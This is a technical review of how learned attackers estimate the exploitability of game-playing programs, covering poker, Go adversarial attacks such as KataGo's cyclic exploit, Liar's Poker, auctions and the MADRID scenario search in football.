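The easiest target in the 2022 version picks every action at random. Against it, ISMCTS-BR reached 98% of the exact best-response value in Leduc poker and 95–97% in three small versions of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. It reached 96–99% on four small maps of Scotland Yard, a board game about chasing a fugitive. In chess it scored 90%, assuming a perfect attacker would beat a random player every time. The 2020 version reports a similar shortfall and attributes it to draws, which made up about a tenth of the games.

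A random player ignores the state of the game, so an attacker has little to learn about it. For a less trivial target, the researchers stopped CFR+, a standard algorithm for approximating equilibria, after ten iterations, when its strategy was still exploitable. Against that strategy, ISMCTS-BR won between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact value in seven small games. When CFR+ ran for more iterations, ISMCTS-BR still came close to the exact value, but the percentages became erratic because a tiny absolute error is a large fraction of an exploitability near zero.

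Limit hold'em is the largest poker game in these tests that has exact values. The next table gives NashConv, the sum of the attacker's winnings from the two seats, in mbb/h.

| Target | Exact value | LBR | Learned attacker, 2020 | Learned attacker, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 (100%) | 1,500 (100%) |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,310 | 1,610 (69%) | 2,270 (97%) |
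| Plays at random | 8,800 | 5,690 | 8,710 (99%) | 7,960 (90%) |

(The main text of the 2020 version describes this game as no-limit, but the table's caption and the exact values are for limit.)

Between the two versions, the result against the calling player rose by 28 percentage points and the result against the random player fell by almost nine. The 2022 text does not explain the change. A learned attacker's error depends on the target, and apparently also on details of the implementation or the training run, so it cannot be corrected by a fixed percentage. The highest bound in each row is 99% for both the calling player and the random player, but no single method achieves both.

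In no-limit hold'em, where the attacker could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in, ISMCTS-BR won 49.7 big blinds per hand from a player who always calls, compared with 49.0 for LBR and an exact value of about 50. The difference was much larger against a player who calls or raises with equal probability, from whom ISMCTS-BR won 47.9 and LBR won 24.4 at best.

The lowest score in no-limit was 77%, against a player who always raises. This is a lower bound, because the researchers did not have the exact value and instead divided by an upper bound of 50, the value against a player who only calls. An attacker can wait for the last card at almost no cost against the calling player but has to pay to see each card against constant raises, so the true maximum is probably below 50 and the true percentage above 77. Still, the always-raising player seems harder to exploit fully, since in limit hold'em,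 where the exact value is available, ISMCTS-BR won 89% of it against this player, its lowest score against any of the fixed-rule players.

Some of the error comes from the neural network. In one experiment in the 2020 version, an attacker that kept a separate table entry for every decision point in Leduc poker won 99.6% of the exact value against a random player. With a neural network in place of the table, it won 86%. A table is impossible in a large game, so results from a tabular attacker overstate the accuracy one can expect there.

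The learning curve shows how much training an attacker needs to exploit a policy, which the final score does not. The 2022 version compares two Leduc poker strategies, one that always folds and one from seven iterations of CFR+. Their exact exploitabilities are almost identical, at 1 and 1.01, but the attacker needed more training to exploit the CFR+ strategy.

Learning a best response takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker, an exact best response to a target stored as a table takes 30 microseconds to compute, while the 2020 attacker took 150 seconds, five million times as long. The larger 2022 experiments each used roughly 128 of Google's TPU chips to play the games and four more to train the network. The researchers see little reason to use a learned attacker where an exact calculation is feasible.

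### What happened against a strong poker program

The targets so far were either very weak or played small games. The researchers chose Slumbot as a strong target in a large game. LBR had won up to 4,020 mbb/h against it. Slumbot's author, Eric Jackson, supplied the data files for the 2016 version, and the researchers ran them with newer code and the configuration he thought was the closest match. ISMCTS-BR could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in, and it won 1,259 mbb/h against Slumbot.

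That is more than LBR won when it could choose any of its actions in every round (763 with 56 bet sizes, and 522 with only folding and calling). But LBR won 4,020 when it checked and called for two rounds and then used the same four actions as ISMCTS-BR. ISMCTS-BR could have played the same way. If the reconstructed Slumbot plays like the original, a best response limited to those four actions must therefore win at least about 4,020, and ISMCTS-BR won at most 31% of what that best response would win.

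High scores in the calibration tests are therefore a poor guide to accuracy against a strong program. The researchers used them during development to confirm that the method works and that the code has no serious bugs, but high scores do not show that the attacker will find most of the weakness in a large game. The shortfall may arise because the benefit of waiting comes only several decisions later. An attacker that has not yet learned to play the last two rounds well gains little by waiting for them, and if it seldom reaches them with a large pot, it is slow to learn how to play them. Forcing the learned attacker to wait, as Lisý and Bowling did with LBR, would test this explanation, but the researchers did not restrict its actions by round.

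"Approximate Exploitability: Learning a Best Response in Large Games" concludes that LBR's advantage came from poker-specific hand-tuning, and that ISMCTS-BR found a substantial weakness without any. Both points are fair, and ISMCTS-BR has uses that LBR does not, since it also works in Scotland Yard and chess. For Slumbot, however, the ISMCTS-BR result does not improve on the lower bound on exploitability that LBR already gives.

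### Exact values for larger games

There is a lot of room for better calibration on games between Leduc poker and no-limit hold'em. Rudolph and colleagues' exact-exploitability code, exp-a-spiel, covers five games in that range. It avoids writing out the game tree by storing a strategy as the probabilities of a player's own sequences of actions, which takes far less memory, and by generating payoffs as needed. In the four board games, it also splits the work after the first two moves, which have 81 possible combinations, and runs the parts in parallel.

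This made the calculation fast enough to cover about 7,000 training runs of seven algorithms without a learned attacker. It also lets other researchers test an attacker on games that are too large to memorise. Exact results still tend to come from very small games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* ranks programs in more than 400 games but reports exploitability in only three: Leduc poker, liar's dice and the even smaller Kuhn poker.

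### Fixed budgets and failed attackers

*NashDreamer*, which trains players partly inside a learned model of the game, reports exact values for three games, including a hidden-move version of tic-tac-toe that exp-a-spiel also covers. For Battleship on a 5 × 5 board and 13-card Goofspiel, where the exact calculation is infeasible, it uses PPO attackers. For each target, the researchers train ten attackers in each seat, from different random seeds, for 3,000 steps each. They evaluate every attacker over 100,000 games, keep the best one in each seat and add the two values to estimate NashConv.

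The attackers' training budget is a tenth of what the longest-trained targets had. The researchers justify this by arguing that attacking a fixed opponent is much easier than finding an equilibrium. They also warn that the results can be compared only with others at the same budget, since more training could raise any of them. A value of 0.2 from these attackers therefore cannot be compared with an exact value of 0.3 from another paper.

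Keeping the best of ten attackers gives a noticeably higher estimate than averaging over all ten. For the least exploitable program in Goofspiel, the estimate was 0.168 with the best attacker in each seat and 0.093 with the average. In Battleship, the corresponding figures were 0.817 and 0.612. Picking the highest of several noisy results biases the estimate slightly upwards, but with 100,000 games per attacker this bias should be small compared with these gaps. Most of the difference must therefore be real, so a single training run can easily miss much of the weakness that another run of the same algorithm finds.

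The rankings were more stable than the values. In Goofspiel the order of the five training methods did not change, and in Battleship one neighbouring pair swapped places at each of the three training stages tested. A fixed budget can therefore be adequate for comparing programs even when it gives a poor estimate of how exploitable each one is. This is not guaranteed, though, because a program whose weaknesses are harder for PPO to find will look less exploitable than it is.

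The researchers also check for attackers that have plainly failed. One available strategy is always to copy the target, so a best response can never earn less than the target earns in that seat against itself:

$$\max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

If a trained attacker earns less than the right-hand side, its training fell short, and the result is not evidence that the target is strong. *NashDreamer* marks such results with a dagger. None of the best-of-ten results needed one, and the only average that did was the 0.093 in Goofspiel, where the attackers fell short against two of the ten trained copies of the program.

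The check is most useful when applied to each seat separately. In a zero-sum game the two self-play values cancel, so the total can be positive even when the attacker in one seat has failed. A failed attacker is easy to replace with a copy of the target, which raises the estimated gain in that seat to zero. That estimate is uninformative, but the true gain can be zero, whereas it can't be negative. Passing the check proves very little, since an attacker can beat the self-play value and still miss most of the weakness.

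Despite these limits, the attackers revealed a difference that head-to-head win rates did not. In 13-card Goofspiel, training inside the learned model reduced the estimated NashConv from 0.356 to 0.168 for the same learning algorithm.

### Calibrating on small games before using large ones

A PPO attacker can also be tested on small versions of the game it is meant for. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) did this with takeover auctions. Two bidders compete for a company whose value neither knows, and each has one or more noisy private estimates of it. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid. Each bidder's score is its own profit minus the other's, which makes the game zero-sum.

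Naboulsi mixed a near-equilibrium strategy with random bidding in various proportions and computed the exact exploitability of each mixture, which gave targets of known weakness. PPO attackers were then trained with five seeds to exploit each target.

| Private estimates per bidder | Exact exploitability | Learned attacker's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
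| 3 | 0.966 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 0.184 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

The first value is slightly above the true value because of sampling error. Otherwise the attacker is accurate for large weaknesses and misses a larger share as they get smaller. Naboulsi considers it reliable for weaknesses down to about 0.04 when bidders have one private estimate and about 0.10 when they have three.

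Each bidder in the large auction receives eight estimates, which produces about 6.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible histories. The attacker scored 0.999 against random bidding, 0.071 against a naive player who bids its best guess of the company's value, and 0.000 against policies trained with PPO or a closely related algorithm. Naboulsi interprets the zeros as exploitability below about 0.04 but says they do not certify an equilibrium.

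Even 0.04 looks optimistic, because the threshold had already risen to 0.10 with three estimates, and nobody can measure it with eight. As supporting evidence, Naboulsi shows that a "floor" did not rise in a smaller auction as the number of estimates went from one to four. But that floor is the sampling noise in the evaluation games, not the size of weakness that the attacker fails to find. Naboulsi also doubled the attacker's training and enlarged its network, and its scores against the random and naive bidders did not change. This suggests that the attacker had already found all the weaknesses of those two bidders, but they are much easier targets than the trained policies.

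The calibration targets have a similar problem. A player who sometimes bids at random makes crude mistakes in every situation, whereas a trained policy's mistakes may be rare and specific. Each bidder also acts only once per game, so the attacker never has to learn to wait, which may be what the learned attacker failed to do against Slumbot. Finally, Naboulsi reports negative estimates as zero, so a reader cannot tell whether the attackers matched the trained policies' self-play value or fell short of it. The dagger in *NashDreamer* provides that information.

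### Three or more players

In games with more than two players, researchers usually have the attacker play one seat and frozen copies of the target play the rest. The attacker still faces a fixed environment, so the same learning methods apply, but the result is less informative than in a two-player game.

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used this set-up in *Beyond Reasoning* to test Solly, their program for Liar's Poker. In the three-player version, each player has a private hand of three digits between 1 and 3. A bid, such as "four 2s", is a claim about how often a digit appears across all the hands. Players take turns challenging the current bid or making a higher one. If everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder may raise it once. If the final bid is correct, the bidder collects one unit from each opponent, and otherwise pays one unit to each.

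A separate DQN attacker for each seat trained for a million steps against two copies of Solly. The attackers won about 1.0 unit per round, out of a possible 2, when Solly had trained for only 10,000 steps. They won about 0.25 against later versions, with no material difference between the seats.

Payoffs in this game sum to zero, so three copies of Solly playing each other average zero across the seats. The attacker's 0.25 is therefore an estimate of the average gain from deviating, which is how exploitability is defined for any number of players. The two remaining copies of Solly lose 0.25 between them, or 0.125 each on average, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game the target loses as much as the attacker wins.

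To see whether the attacker was too weak, Dewey and colleagues tried a DQN with hidden layers four times as large, and it won no more than the smaller one. The low score is therefore unlikely to be due to a shortage of network capacity. The policy under attack may still have a weakness that DQN tends to miss at any size, for instance because DQN explores too little. Attackers trained with other algorithms would test that better.

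Attacks by a single deviator also miss weaknesses that several opponents could exploit together. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is safe against every opponent. With three players, equilibrium means only that no player gains by switching policies alone, so a player can follow an equilibrium policy and still lose if both opponents switch. There can also be several equilibria, and players who each follow a different one may not be in equilibrium together. Solly could therefore lose at a three-player table even with an exact exploitability of zero.

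Dewey and colleagues saw a possible example when they tested Solly against OpenAI's o3 language model. In the two-player game, Solly beat o3 by 9 units per 100 hands. At a table with two copies of o3, one copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12, and Solly lost 3. The researchers think this was an unintended form of collusion. Both copies bid according to expected value and treated other players' bids as honest, so one copy's bids gave the other reliable information about its hand. The loss is small, and the researchers call these tests preliminary. But the DQN attackers could not have revealed this kind of weakness, because each copy of Solly in their games faced one attacker and another Solly, never two opponents whose strategies happened to help each other.

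## What does a failed or partial attack say about a strong agent?

Full-size Go and chess have no exact exploitability values to check a learned attacker against. They also have no equivalent of local best response (LBR), which showed that the learned attacker fell short against Slumbot. When an attack fails, the win rate alone can't show whether the target is sound or the attacker was badly trained. In Go, researchers have repeatedly trained the attacker differently after a failed attack and then beaten the same target. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, although knowing how much training a successful attack needs is useful.

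### Two Go programs and one attacker

The 2022 version of *Approximate Exploitability* tested its learned attacker, ISMCTS-BR, against two Go programs built like AlphaZero. The programs differed in how they trained the value network, which predicts the winner. AlphaZero MSE trained it on the final results of games, while AlphaZero TD25 trained it partly on the network's own predictions 25 steps later. Both ran 800 simulations before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that AlphaZero at this setting plays between the level of the top 300 humans and slightly above the best of them.

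MSE won only 23.25% of its games against TD25. The learned attacker, however, won about 40% of its games against TD25 and only about 20% against MSE. The researchers concluded that MSE was less exploitable, and warned that anyone who chose between the programs by head-to-head results would overlook their worst-case performance.

These numbers don't support that conclusion. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the attackers earned −0.6 per game against MSE and −0.2 against TD25. A copy of the target would earn 0, so both attackers fail the check that *NashDreamer* marks with a dagger, and neither result is an informative lower bound on exploitability. TD25 was also a better attacker against MSE than the one used.

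| Attacker | Win rate against MSE | Win rate against TD25 |
|---|---|---|
| ISMCTS-BR | about 20% | about 40% |
| Copy of the target | 50% | 50% |
| The other AlphaZero program | 76.75% | 23.25% |

The best result in each column gives a lower bound on exploitability of 0.535 for MSE and 0 for TD25, which reverses the paper's order. This shows that a learned attacker's result can be worse than a bound the experimenters already have. TD25 isn't necessarily safer, because its true exploitability may be far above zero.

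Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call TD25's wins an attack. They look for an attacker that beats the target but loses to players the target can beat, because that suggests a specific flaw and not just a stronger opponent. This requirement is sensible for diagnosing a program, but exploitability measures an opponent's winnings regardless of how it gets them.

### Training the attacker in stages

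The researchers then trained the attacker on progressively stronger versions of AlphaZero, starting with one that ran a single simulation per move and carrying the attacker's network over to versions that ran 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. They report results of around 90% for this curriculum. Wang and colleagues read the same learning curves as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against the version with 800 simulations. If that reading is right, 65% is the figure to compare with the earlier 20% and 40%.

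Even 65% is 25 percentage points above the better of the earlier results. The improvement comes from the attacker's training, because AlphaZero with 800 simulations was no weaker than before. The original gap between MSE and TD25 was only 20 points, so it may reflect how easily the attacker learned against each program. Separate curriculum results for the two programs would show whether their order stays the same, but the text gives only the overall figure. It also gives no comparison of total training time, and longer training for the staged attacker could account for some of the gain.

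The attacker was also handicapped because, while planning, it predicted AlphaZero's replies from the policy network alone, although the real program also ran 800 simulations. Wang and colleagues measured how much this can matter in their attacks on KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code. When KataGo searched 8 positions (or "visits") per move, one attacker won 15% of its games when it predicted replies from the policy network alone and 88% when it also simulated KataGo's search. Their best attacker gained nothing from the more accurate prediction, at least up to 128 visits, so how much the less accurate prediction weakens an attack depends on the exploit.

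### When the attacker never wins

The 2020 version of *Approximate Exploitability* reports attacks on copies of an AlphaZero-style chess program saved at different points in its training. The attacker learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 minibatches (small batches of training positions), but it found no weakness in the copy saved after 100,000 or in any later one. Three separate runs gave similar results, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain the failure.

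The paper attributes the failure to a lack of learning signal. The attacker started with a random network and lost every game. If every game ends the same way, the network cannot learn from the results which of its moves were better.

The chess program was not very strong, and anyone could have exploited it by running the standard chess engine Stockfish at full strength. With search, the program could beat Stockfish at level 5 but not at any higher level, and without search it couldn't beat level 0. So it can't have stopped being exploitable somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 minibatches, even though the result, taken at face value, suggests that it did.

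The researchers suggested starting the attacker from a network that had already learned from the target's self-play games. A curriculum deals with the same problem by starting with an opponent weak enough for the attacker to beat. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum. Their attacker could learn from games it lost as well, because KataGo's training method teaches the network to predict things besides the winner, such as which player will own each point on the board.

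### Does a scoring trick count as a weakness?

The 2020 attack on Go was much more successful. Without any search, the target had beaten two established programs, Pachi and GNU Go, in every game. The attacker learned to defeat it at every number of simulations tested, although more simulations made the exploit slower to find. The attacker waited until the board was almost full. Both players then passed, which ends the game, and the computer scored the position as a win for the attacker, so it won without playing better Go.

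Human players would have scored the game as a win for AlphaZero, because they agree on which stones are "dead", meaning that they cannot avoid capture, and remove them before counting, while most computer Go environments leave them on the board. AlphaZero's value network rated passing as a certain win. In one game, further search cut the estimate from 1.0 to 0.23, but by then the program had run so many simulations of passing that it passed anyway. The researchers' best guess is that AlphaZero had seen such boards only at the start of its self-play training and later stopped evaluating them as losses.

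Whether this is a weakness depends on which game the estimate is meant to describe. Exploitability depends on the payoffs, and the program did lose under the computer's scoring, so the result is evidence of a weakness under those rules but not under human scoring. The main text of the 2022 version doesn't describe how its Go attackers won, so it is unclear whether the later win rates depend on the same trick.

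Wang and colleagues faced this objection when their first attacker beat KataGo by luring it into passing too early. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of their estimate for KataGo's own training. They point out that KataGo had trained on these scoring rules at least as often as on any others, and that they had switched off the optional features that make it pass earlier against people. KataGo also seriously misjudged the outcome. After its final move, it predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, when it was about to lose by 86.

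They also blocked the trick and attacked again, which is a good way to check for other weaknesses. They stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the first attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. A new attacker found a different exploit, now called the cyclic attack, in which it lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. This attacker won 97.3% of its games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, so it wasn't exploiting a side effect of the new passing rule. The passing trick failed once KataGo used 32 visits or more. It was a real weakness of KataGo without search, but it matters little to anyone who runs KataGo with a normal amount of search.

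An attacker's win should not count if it depends on a limit that is part of the experiment but not the game, because such a win is not evidence about the target. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, noticed that one of their attackers was dragging games out to a 900-move limit, which they had set to save computing time. The software scored the unfinished board, so the attacker could have won games it would have lost if play had continued. They began counting games that reached the limit as losses for the attacker, and the share of such games fell from 59% to 22%. A larger penalty reduced it to zero.

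### Attack difficulty as a second measure

In Leduc poker, a strategy that always folds and the CFR+ strategy were almost equally exploitable, but an attacker needed more training to beat the CFR+ strategy. To beat a player who always folds, an attacker only has to learn to bet. The CFR+ strategy presumably makes different mistakes with different cards, which take longer to discover.

Difficulty is especially useful in Go, where the exact exploitability of any beatable deterministic program is the maximum. Tseng and colleagues define it as the least computation needed to train an attacker that beats the target in a chosen share of games. The attacker may use no more computation per move than the target. In symbols, with $q$ for the required win rate and $C(T)$ for the cost of a training method $T$,

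$$D_q(\pi) = \min_T \{\, C(T) : \text{the attacker trained by } T \text{ beats } \pi \text{ with probability at least } q \,\}.$$

Nobody can try every training method, so an experiment gives only an upper bound on difficulty. A bad attacker makes exploitability look too low and difficulty look too high, and both errors make the target seem stronger than it is. At $q = 0.5$, the resources used to train the target always give a trivial upper bound, since a copy of the target wins half its games against it.

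The table gives figures from Tseng and colleagues for the original cyclic attack and for attacks on programs with some defence against it. From December 2022, KataGo's developer added cyclic positions to its self-play training. Tseng and colleagues built two other defended programs. For one, they spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they trained a Go program with a transformer network instead of KataGo's convolutional one, in case the network's design caused the vulnerability. The attackers always used 600 visits.

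| Target | Attacker's training, GPU-days | As a share of target's training | Target's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 2,223 | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 3,378 | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,476 | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3,671 | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3,671 | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defence | 7,337 | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
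| Transformer program | 2,632 | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

(Wang and colleagues put the first attack at 14% because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's own training.)

These compute figures include the training of the earlier attackers from which the later ones started. Someone who already has the previous attacker needs much less compute. The attack on the May 2024 network took only 293 additional GPU-days, less than 1% of that network's own training. People can also copy an exploit. A Go expert among the authors learned the cyclic attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Difficulty therefore mostly measures the effort needed to discover an exploit, which can take very little effort to repeat.

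The figures are also unreliable for ranking targets. The December 2023 network took 1,098 additional GPU-days to exploit, almost four times as many as the May 2024 network, which had trained against more attacks. Tseng and colleagues doubt that the December network was really harder to exploit. They suspect that its attacker followed an unnecessarily long curriculum and happened to learn a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. A further test supports this explanation. At 65,536 visits, the attacker trained on the May network won 35% of its games against the December network, while the December network's own attacker won 27%.

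How hard a target is to exploit also depends on how much search it uses. After 500 GPU-days, a new attacker was winning more than 60% of its games against the nine-round program at 256 visits, sooner than the first cyclic attacker had learned to exploit undefended KataGo. Yet after 1,401 GPU-days it won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The defence therefore looks useless at 256 visits but almost complete at 4,096.

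### How far to trust "no exploit found"

KataGo's first defence looked successful against the old attack. The original cyclic attacker won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network, which used only 32 visits. That result is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 7%, but this margin allows only for chance in this one attacker's games. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training against defended networks, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

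The same thing happened a year later. KataGo's developer added positions from two newer attacks to the training data. By May 2024, one attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to zero over 200 games, but the next attacker won 75% of its games.

In those cases, old attackers failed against a target that had trained against them, but attackers can also fail against the target they trained on. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their own targets, which could easily have been mistaken for progress in defence. The round 9 attacker then beat the targets from every round, even when they searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers probably got stuck refining the first strategy that partly worked. Two of them had also trained for only about 300 GPU-days in their round, compared with about 1,000 for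 the round 9 attacker.

A plateau in the attacker's improvement is also poor evidence that no stronger attack exists. The attacker that won 4% of games against the nine-round program at 4,096 visits had levelled off, as had a second one that started from a different network and won 5%. The round 9 attacker won 59% at the same setting. The first cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo playing with a lot of search, so stopping that run early would have missed the best-known weakness in computer Go.

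The choice of starting network can also affect whether an attack succeeds. Tseng and colleagues started one attacker as a copy of KataGo, which should have given it a large advantage over a beginner. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other attackers had clearly improved. They couldn't rule out that it would have improved later.

Ordinary matches are still a useful check on these attackers, as they were with MSE and TD25. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 version of KataGo beat the nine-round program in 66% of games, compared with 59% for the dedicated attacker. The 2022 version was not designed as an attacker, but it gives the better lower bound on exploitability at that setting.

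Repeated failures can suggest that an exploit is hard to find, but not that none exists. Two new attackers won 81% and 91% of their games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096, whereas the first cyclic attacker had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at higher visit counts. The nine-round defence probably did make exploits that survive heavy search harder to find. Such exploits still existed, though, since the round 9 attacker won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

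In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested another defence, a network that mixes convolutional layers, which capture local patterns, with transformer layers, which can relate distant parts of the board. They report that the probability of a successful cyclic attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91%, but they measured this on 24 games from the original attacker, which had never trained against their network. In a similar test, the transformer program built by Tseng and colleagues lost only 2.5% of its games to the original attacker at 512 visits. After roughly 400 GPU-days of further training against that program, the attacker won 78% of games even at 65,536 visits. Ju and colleagues leave tests with other attackers to future work.

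## How does regret against a reference policy score a scenario?

Most of the attackers in the Go experiments took hundreds of GPU-days or more to train, and each relied on one main exploit. MADRID, a method by Samvelyan and colleagues, searches for weaknesses in a football program without training an attacker. It takes 51 existing policies, all nominally weaker than the target, and looks for starting positions from which one of them does better against the target than the target does against itself. The size of that difference is the regret, which serves as the scenario's score. This is a form of approximate exploitability in which the attacker must come from a fixed list and only one team changes its policy.

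### The football program under test

Google Research Football simulates matches between two teams of eleven. In the full version, a program controls each of a team's ten outfield players separately, while simple rules control the goalkeeper. A match lasts five minutes, or 3,000 steps, and at each step every player takes one of 19 actions, such as moving, passing or shooting. The simulator is partly random, so the same shot from the same place can go in or miss.

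The target policy, TiZero, learned this game without any examples of good play, training for 45 days on 800 CPUs and two GPUs (Lin, Huang and colleagues, *TiZero*, 2023). It began with easy scenarios close to the opponent's goal and moved on to full matches against earlier copies of itself, more often facing the copies it was less likely to beat. In the final evaluation it won 85% of its matches and lost 6.5%. Its rating on TrueSkill, which is based on match results, was 45.2, compared with 37.2 for the strongest earlier program, TiKick, and 24.9 for the hardest bot that comes with the simulator. These results don't suggest that TiZero could learn anything from the bot.

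### How MADRID scores and keeps a scenario

A scenario consists of 42 numbers, the coordinates of the twenty outfield players and the ball. The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts, and it has a separate grid of this kind for each reference policy. Of the 51 references, 48 are earlier versions of TiZero saved during its training, and the other three are the simulator's scripted bots (easy, medium and hard). That makes 8,160 cells in all. The search puts some randomly generated scenarios into each grid and then repeats the following steps:

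1. It picks a stored scenario, along with the reference policy whose grid the scenario is in.
2. It shifts every player and the ball by a random amount. The standard deviation is 0.1, on a pitch where starting positions span 1.8 units lengthwise and 0.8 across.
3. It plays the new scenario with the reference controlling the first team and TiZero the second (cross-play). It also plays the scenario with TiZero controlling both teams (self-play). Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, about 13 seconds of match time. The result is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal.
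4. It subtracts the self-play result from the cross-play result and averages the difference over four repetitions.
5. It compares the score with that of any occupant of the matching cell in the same reference's grid, and keeps the higher-scoring scenario.

Suppose the reference scores in three of its four plays and the fourth is goalless. TiZero, starting from the same positions against a copy of itself, scores once, concedes once and draws 0-0 twice. The reference averages 0.75 and TiZero averages 0, so the estimated regret is 0.75, and the scenario replaces an occupant whose score is 0.5.

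The actual search is more directed than described in step 2. It uses CMA-ME, a variant of MAP-Elites that adapts later changes based on which earlier ones improved the archive.

An earlier method, *MAESTRO* (2023), also stores scenarios with high estimated regret, but it uses them to train a program. It estimates regret separately for each pair of scenario and opponent, whereas in MADRID the opponent is always the target.

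Samvelyan and colleagues describe MADRID as fast compared with methods that train an attacker, and it needs only the target's actions, not access to its network. However, 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days on one GPU and ten CPUs, and the researchers appear to have run the search separately for each reference. If so, covering all the references took about 430 GPU-days for each of the three random seeds, which is more than some of the later Go attacks needed once an earlier attacker was available. But MADRID produces thousands of scored scenarios, and its runs can be done in parallel.

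### The score as a gain from deviating

To connect this score with exploitability, treat each team as one player and a single scenario $\theta$ as a complete game. With $T$ for the target policy, $r$ for a reference policy and $V$ for the first team's average result, as before, MADRID's estimate is

$$\hat{R}_r(\theta) = V(r, T \mid \theta) - V(T, T \mid \theta).$$

This is the first team's gain from deviating to $r$. If $r$ were a best response, the gain would equal the $\delta_i$ in the definition of exploitability. *Approximate Exploitability* replaces the best response with a trained attacker, and MADRID replaces it with a policy from its list.

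MADRID measures only the first team's gain, so the self-play results don't cancel as they do in NashConv, and MADRID has to play the target against itself to measure the first team's result. That result is often far from zero because randomly placed players rarely give the two teams equal chances.

For example, suppose the first team starts near the opponent's goal, and TiZero earns 0.5 there against its own copy. Against TiZero, a reference policy earns 0.75 as the first team and 0 as the second. Switching to the reference therefore gains the first team 0.25 and the second team, which had been earning −0.5, gains 0.5. The approximate NashConv is 0.75, which is also the sum of the reference's two results, and the approximate exploitability is half of that. MADRID would score this scenario only 0.25. To find the larger gain, it would have to reach the mirror image of the scenario, in which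 the teams have swapped positions and the ball is at the other end. The grid covers the whole pitch, so the search can get there, but it does not deliberately test scenarios in mirrored pairs.

The list is also a weak substitute for a trained attacker, because TiZero's earlier versions never played the finished TiZero, which had itself practised against earlier copies. Low regret against these references is therefore weak evidence that TiZero plays a scenario well. Positive regret is more surprising, because it means TiZero did worse than a policy of a kind it had trained to beat. A stronger program would make a better reference, and FXP might be one candidate. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that FXP won over 94% of its games against TiKick.

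Even an exact measurement of the gain in one scenario would not show how much an opponent could gain in a full match. MADRID places all twenty players directly in the scenario's starting positions, but an opponent who starts from the kick-off can benefit from TiZero's mistake only by steering play into a similar position.

### Why true regret is never negative but an estimate can be

For any fixed scenario, the estimate is a lower bound on the true regret:

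$$\hat{R}_r(\theta) \le \max_{\pi} V(\pi, T \mid \theta) - V(T, T \mid \theta) = R(\theta).$$

The argument is the same as for any other attacker, because $r$ is one of the policies the maximum is taken over and both sides subtract the same self-play result.

True regret can't be negative, because the first team could always keep its old policy. The estimate compares TiZero with one particular reference, so it is negative when that reference does worse. If the reference earns −0.5 where TiZero earns 0, the estimate is −0.5, which is uninformative. As with the failed attackers in *NashDreamer*, an experimenter can replace a negative value with zero by adding TiZero itself to the list of references.

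A cheap way to tighten the bound is to test each stored scenario against the whole list. MADRID tests a scenario only against the reference whose grid it is in. Trying the other 50 would take 200 more plays at four repetitions each, since the self-play results are already available, and the highest expected gain would be the best bound that this list can give. (With only four plays per reference, the highest observed average would be partly luck.)

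The bound also depends on what "optimal policy" means. Samvelyan and colleagues do not say whether it is an equilibrium policy or a best response to this target. If regret were measured against an equilibrium policy, the estimate for the player who always chooses paper in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example would be above the "true" value. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), has a chapter on MADRID but gives a clearer definition in an appendix on MAESTRO. There, the optimal policy is the one that does best given the opponent's policy and the scenario, as the bound requires.

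The three scripted bots may be an exception to the bound. Lin and colleagues note that the hard bot directly controls the underlying game engine, whereas TiZero has to choose from 19 actions. If a bot can do things that no policy limited to those actions could, part of its advantage is not regret in the intended sense. The 48 earlier versions of TiZero don't raise this problem because they have the same inputs and actions as the target.

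### What the search found

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. One generated random scenarios without keeping an archive, and its average estimated regret was slightly below zero. The self-play part of this average should be close to zero, because random placement favours neither team. The negative value therefore mostly reflects the references losing slightly more than they won in 13-second games against TiZero.

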